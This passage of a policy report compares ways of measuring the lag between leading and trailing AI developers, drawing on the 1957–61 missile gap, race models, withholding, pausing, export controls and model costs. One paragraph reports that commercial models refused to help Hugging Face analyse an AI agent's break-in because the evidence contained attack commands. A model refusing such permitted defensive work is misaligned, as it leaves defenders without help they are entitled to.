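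The two papers therefore give different advice about publishing estimates of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to keep their knowledge private when enmity is high or capability matters a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues would encourage this only if a small lead is also likely to settle the race. They also mention a 2021 model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Whether close races are more dangerous therefore depends on the model.

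### The missile gap of 1957–61

In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. It had announced a successful test of one in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* attributes the error to Soviet secrecy and boasting, scarce intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests.

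The estimates of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch varied widely:

| Source | 1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| US Army and Navy, in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later figures | 4 | 105–120 |

The first three rows come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June figure is from a 1961 document published by the State Department, and both September rows are from the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). Emery-Xu and colleagues give the later count of four missiles, against 40 American ones. The 1963 figure is an estimate for October of that year, from another of the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimates*.

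The United States thus had ten times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, which it had thought was ahead. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, exaggerated the most, but even the Army and Navy's low figure for 1961 was more than ten times too high. After satellite photographs corrected the count, the September forecast for 1963 turned out about right.

The choice of measure contributed to the error. The Soviet Union led by the date of the first successful test, but the United States deployed ICBMs first, in 1959. The public debate compared planned American missiles with forecasts of Soviet ones, so it was about a future gap that nobody could yet observe. It also covered only long-range missiles. The September estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe, and that figure hardly changed.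 European planners therefore had good reason to worry about Soviet missiles even though the American ICBM gap was imaginary.

The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a joint estimate, also expressed the dispute in terms of time. The Soviet programme projected by the Air Force could severely damage most American bomber bases in its first salvo by about mid-1961, and the one projected by the CIA could do so late that year, a difference of about half a year. Both projections were wrong, because the September estimate found only a limited threat to the bases.

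After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes simultaneously. According to the CIA history, the corrected estimate gave planners their first basis in over seven years for prioritising weapons purchases. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to illustrate a race in which neither side knows the other's capability and a state that believes it is behind takes more risk. But the mistaken estimate can't explain the whole build-up, because the American force grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 between 1961 and 1965, after officials knew the estimate was wrong.

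The comparison with AI has limits. Anyone can test a public model, so an error about the public gap shouldn't last for years. Unreleased models are more like hidden missiles, because outsiders who see no sign of one still can't rule it out. Once found, missiles are also easier to compare than models, because comparing them takes only a count, not an index. And a mistake that exaggerated a rival's strength in 1960 is no evidence that today's estimates err in the same direction.

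### Matching the measure to the decision

Different decisions call for different measures of the gap:

| Decision | Useful measure | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|
| How fast to strengthen defences | Forward-looking lag in the dangerous ability | Backward-looking lag |
| Whether to withhold a model | Time each group needs to get a substitute | Lag between releases |
| Whether a leader can pause | Trailer's speed without a leader to copy | Trailer's recent speed |
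| Whether to keep export controls | Gap over several years, on a scale that fits the controls' purpose | Accuracy on a test that is becoming too easy |
| Which model to buy, or how far an ability will spread | Cost at a sufficient level of performance | Gap between the best models |

### Preparing defences

Suppose a hospital group needs seven months to replace computers that a model as good as Mythos Preview could break into. It starts in April 2026, when Anthropic announces the model, and wants to finish before attackers can download an equally capable one. GLM-5.2's backward-looking lag in hacking was four months. If the group adds that to April, it will expect attackers to have such a model in August, and may disconnect the computers instead of replacing them.

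If the forward-looking lag in hacking is ten months, the hospitals can finish in November, three months before the danger arrives in February 2027. The mistake can also go the other way. If trailing developers speed up and need only five months, a backward-looking lag of eight months would wrongly suggest that the hospitals can finish in time.

The forecast has to be about hacking ability specifically. Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, so a forecast based on the general ECI would probably have given defenders too early a date. If a developer trained a model for hacking, the same method could give too late a date.

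### Withholding a model

A developer that keeps a model off the public market hopes to delay attackers, but it also delays defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that the lag between releases doesn't measure either delay. A state agency may steal a withheld model, copy its abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign substitute, while a small defender may be able to do none of these.

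In Commey's model, well-equipped attackers and ordinary defenders each have a constant chance per year of finding a substitute. If the average wait is w years, the chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−t/w), where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.72. In the baseline case, attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. After a year, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders still lack a substitute, so releasing the AI model at the start would have helped a larger share of defenders than of attackers. If attackers instead wait five years on average and defenders eight months, 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders still lack one after a year, and release mostly helps attackers. Both cases are compatible with the same lag between releases, including AISI's four to seven months.

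A developer can also give selected defenders the model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The head start works only if the defenders finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute. By Commey's formula, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time if defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it succeeds 11% of the time.

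Commey then compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions, including how much damage casual attackers do and how well built-in safeguards deter them:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then public release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

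Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions and didn't estimate them from data, so these shares aren't probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. Commey's model is more useful for identifying what a developer should find out before withholding an AI model than for choosing a policy.

Restrictions on commercial models can slow defenders. In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A lag calculated from benchmark scores would not reflect this problem, though a single incident can't show how often it happens.

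### Pausing

A leader that pauses development of new models needs to know how quickly the trailer will progress during the pause. Suppose the leader is 8 ECI points ahead and plans to pause for a year, and the trailer has been gaining 12 points a year. At that rate, the trailer would catch up in eight months and overtake the leader before the pause ended. But if half of the trailer's progress came from copying the leader, and the copying stopped when the pause began, catching up would take 16 months, so the leader would still be ahead at the end of the year.

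Copying probably wouldn't stop at once, because the trailer could keep learning from models the leader had already released. It might slow down only as it approached the leader's level, when it would have to find out for itself which methods work. Commey's list of ways to get a substitute includes several kinds of copying, but such a list can't show how much of a trailer's speed depends on them.

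Whether a developer can catch up is easier to measure than whether it needs to copy. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used Arena ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For 12 developers with enough releases, it compared each new model's improvement in a category with how far the developer had trailed its best rival there.

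Developers improved more in categories where they were further behind. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, after allowing for the developer's usual progress in the category and for the general trend. The association was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. Luck could explain part of this, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but the researchers' checks suggest that noise alone doesn't explain the result. They don't claim that competition caused it.

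A leader shouldn't use the 4.8 points to plan a pause. Leaders kept releasing new models during the period measured, so the figure can't show how much of the trailers' progress came from copying and how much from their own research. Abilities that trailers can't easily copy would provide better evidence. Hacking may be one such ability, since K3 is weak at it, though that weakness has other possible explanations.

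The same study shows how the choice of rivals affects conclusions about a race. The field as a whole can move closer to the leader while the gap between two countries widens. From July 2024 to September 2026, the leader's advantage on Arena shrank by 53% over the tenth-ranked model and by 66% over the fiftieth. But between February 2025 and March 2026, the American lead over China on Arena grew from 5 points to 39, according to Stanford HAI.

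In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having more competitors increases the risk. But Raman and colleagues also found that customers of OpenRouter, a model marketplace, spread their use more widely among developers. The effective number of developers, which is the number of equally popular developers that would produce the same concentration, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. That suggests a developer with a small lead doesn't win the whole commercial market, so decisiveness there may be low. A race for a military advantage could be far more decisive.

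### Export controls

Limits on chip exports make the most sense if they preserve a gap that matters. But the same gap can shrink on an older test, where leading models are already near the maximum score, and grow on a scale with no maximum. Analysts who use different measures may therefore disagree about whether the controls are working.

The right scale depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep a rival from ever reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a particular weapon, a growing lead above that level doesn't help. The controls can at best delay the rival, so the useful measure is the length of the delay. If the aim is to stay ahead in a contest where each side's models work against the other's, the lead itself matters, and a scale without a ceiling is better.

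Fogelson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about regulation. If performance has a ceiling, they expect the best abilities to spread to many developers, so rules would need the cooperation of many parties or enforcement through hardware. If there is no ceiling, a few rich developers are likely to keep the lead, and a government could regulate them directly.

Even measured on the right scale, the gap doesn't show what chip controls achieved, because nobody can observe the gap that would have existed without them. The controls also change. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The new rule probably had little effect on models released soon afterwards, so their lag can't show whether it was a mistake. Commey points out that chip controls may slow the training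 of future models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

### Buying and spread

A company with a million routine documents to process should first find out which models do the job well enough, then compare their costs. At the prices per task on the Artificial Analysis index, the work would cost about $40,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $3.25 million with Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek's lower price matters only if its model is good enough, but in that case its lag of several months is irrelevant and choosing the leading model would waste over $3 million.

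Many buyers seem to want models close to the frontier. Raman and colleagues found that models within 150 Arena points of the leader accounted for 70% of the tokens used on OpenRouter. That band is fairly wide, since a model 150 points behind would win only about 30% of votes against the leader.

People who worry about misuse need the same measure as buyers. GLM-5.2 looked slightly more worrying than DeepSeek V4 Pro when judged by lag in hacking. But AISI's costs per network run imply that, for an attack both models can carry out, the same budget buys almost 39 times as many attempts with DeepSeek's model. GLM-5.2 is again the more worrying model for a long attack that only it can complete.

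Hardware can also limit how far an ability spreads. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, but recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Few small groups could run it privately, so its short lag may overstate how quickly it will spread. The rest could rent access from a hosting company, but the company may monitor their use and can cut them off. A weaker model that fits on one machine may reach more attackers sooner, if it is good enough for the attack they plan.
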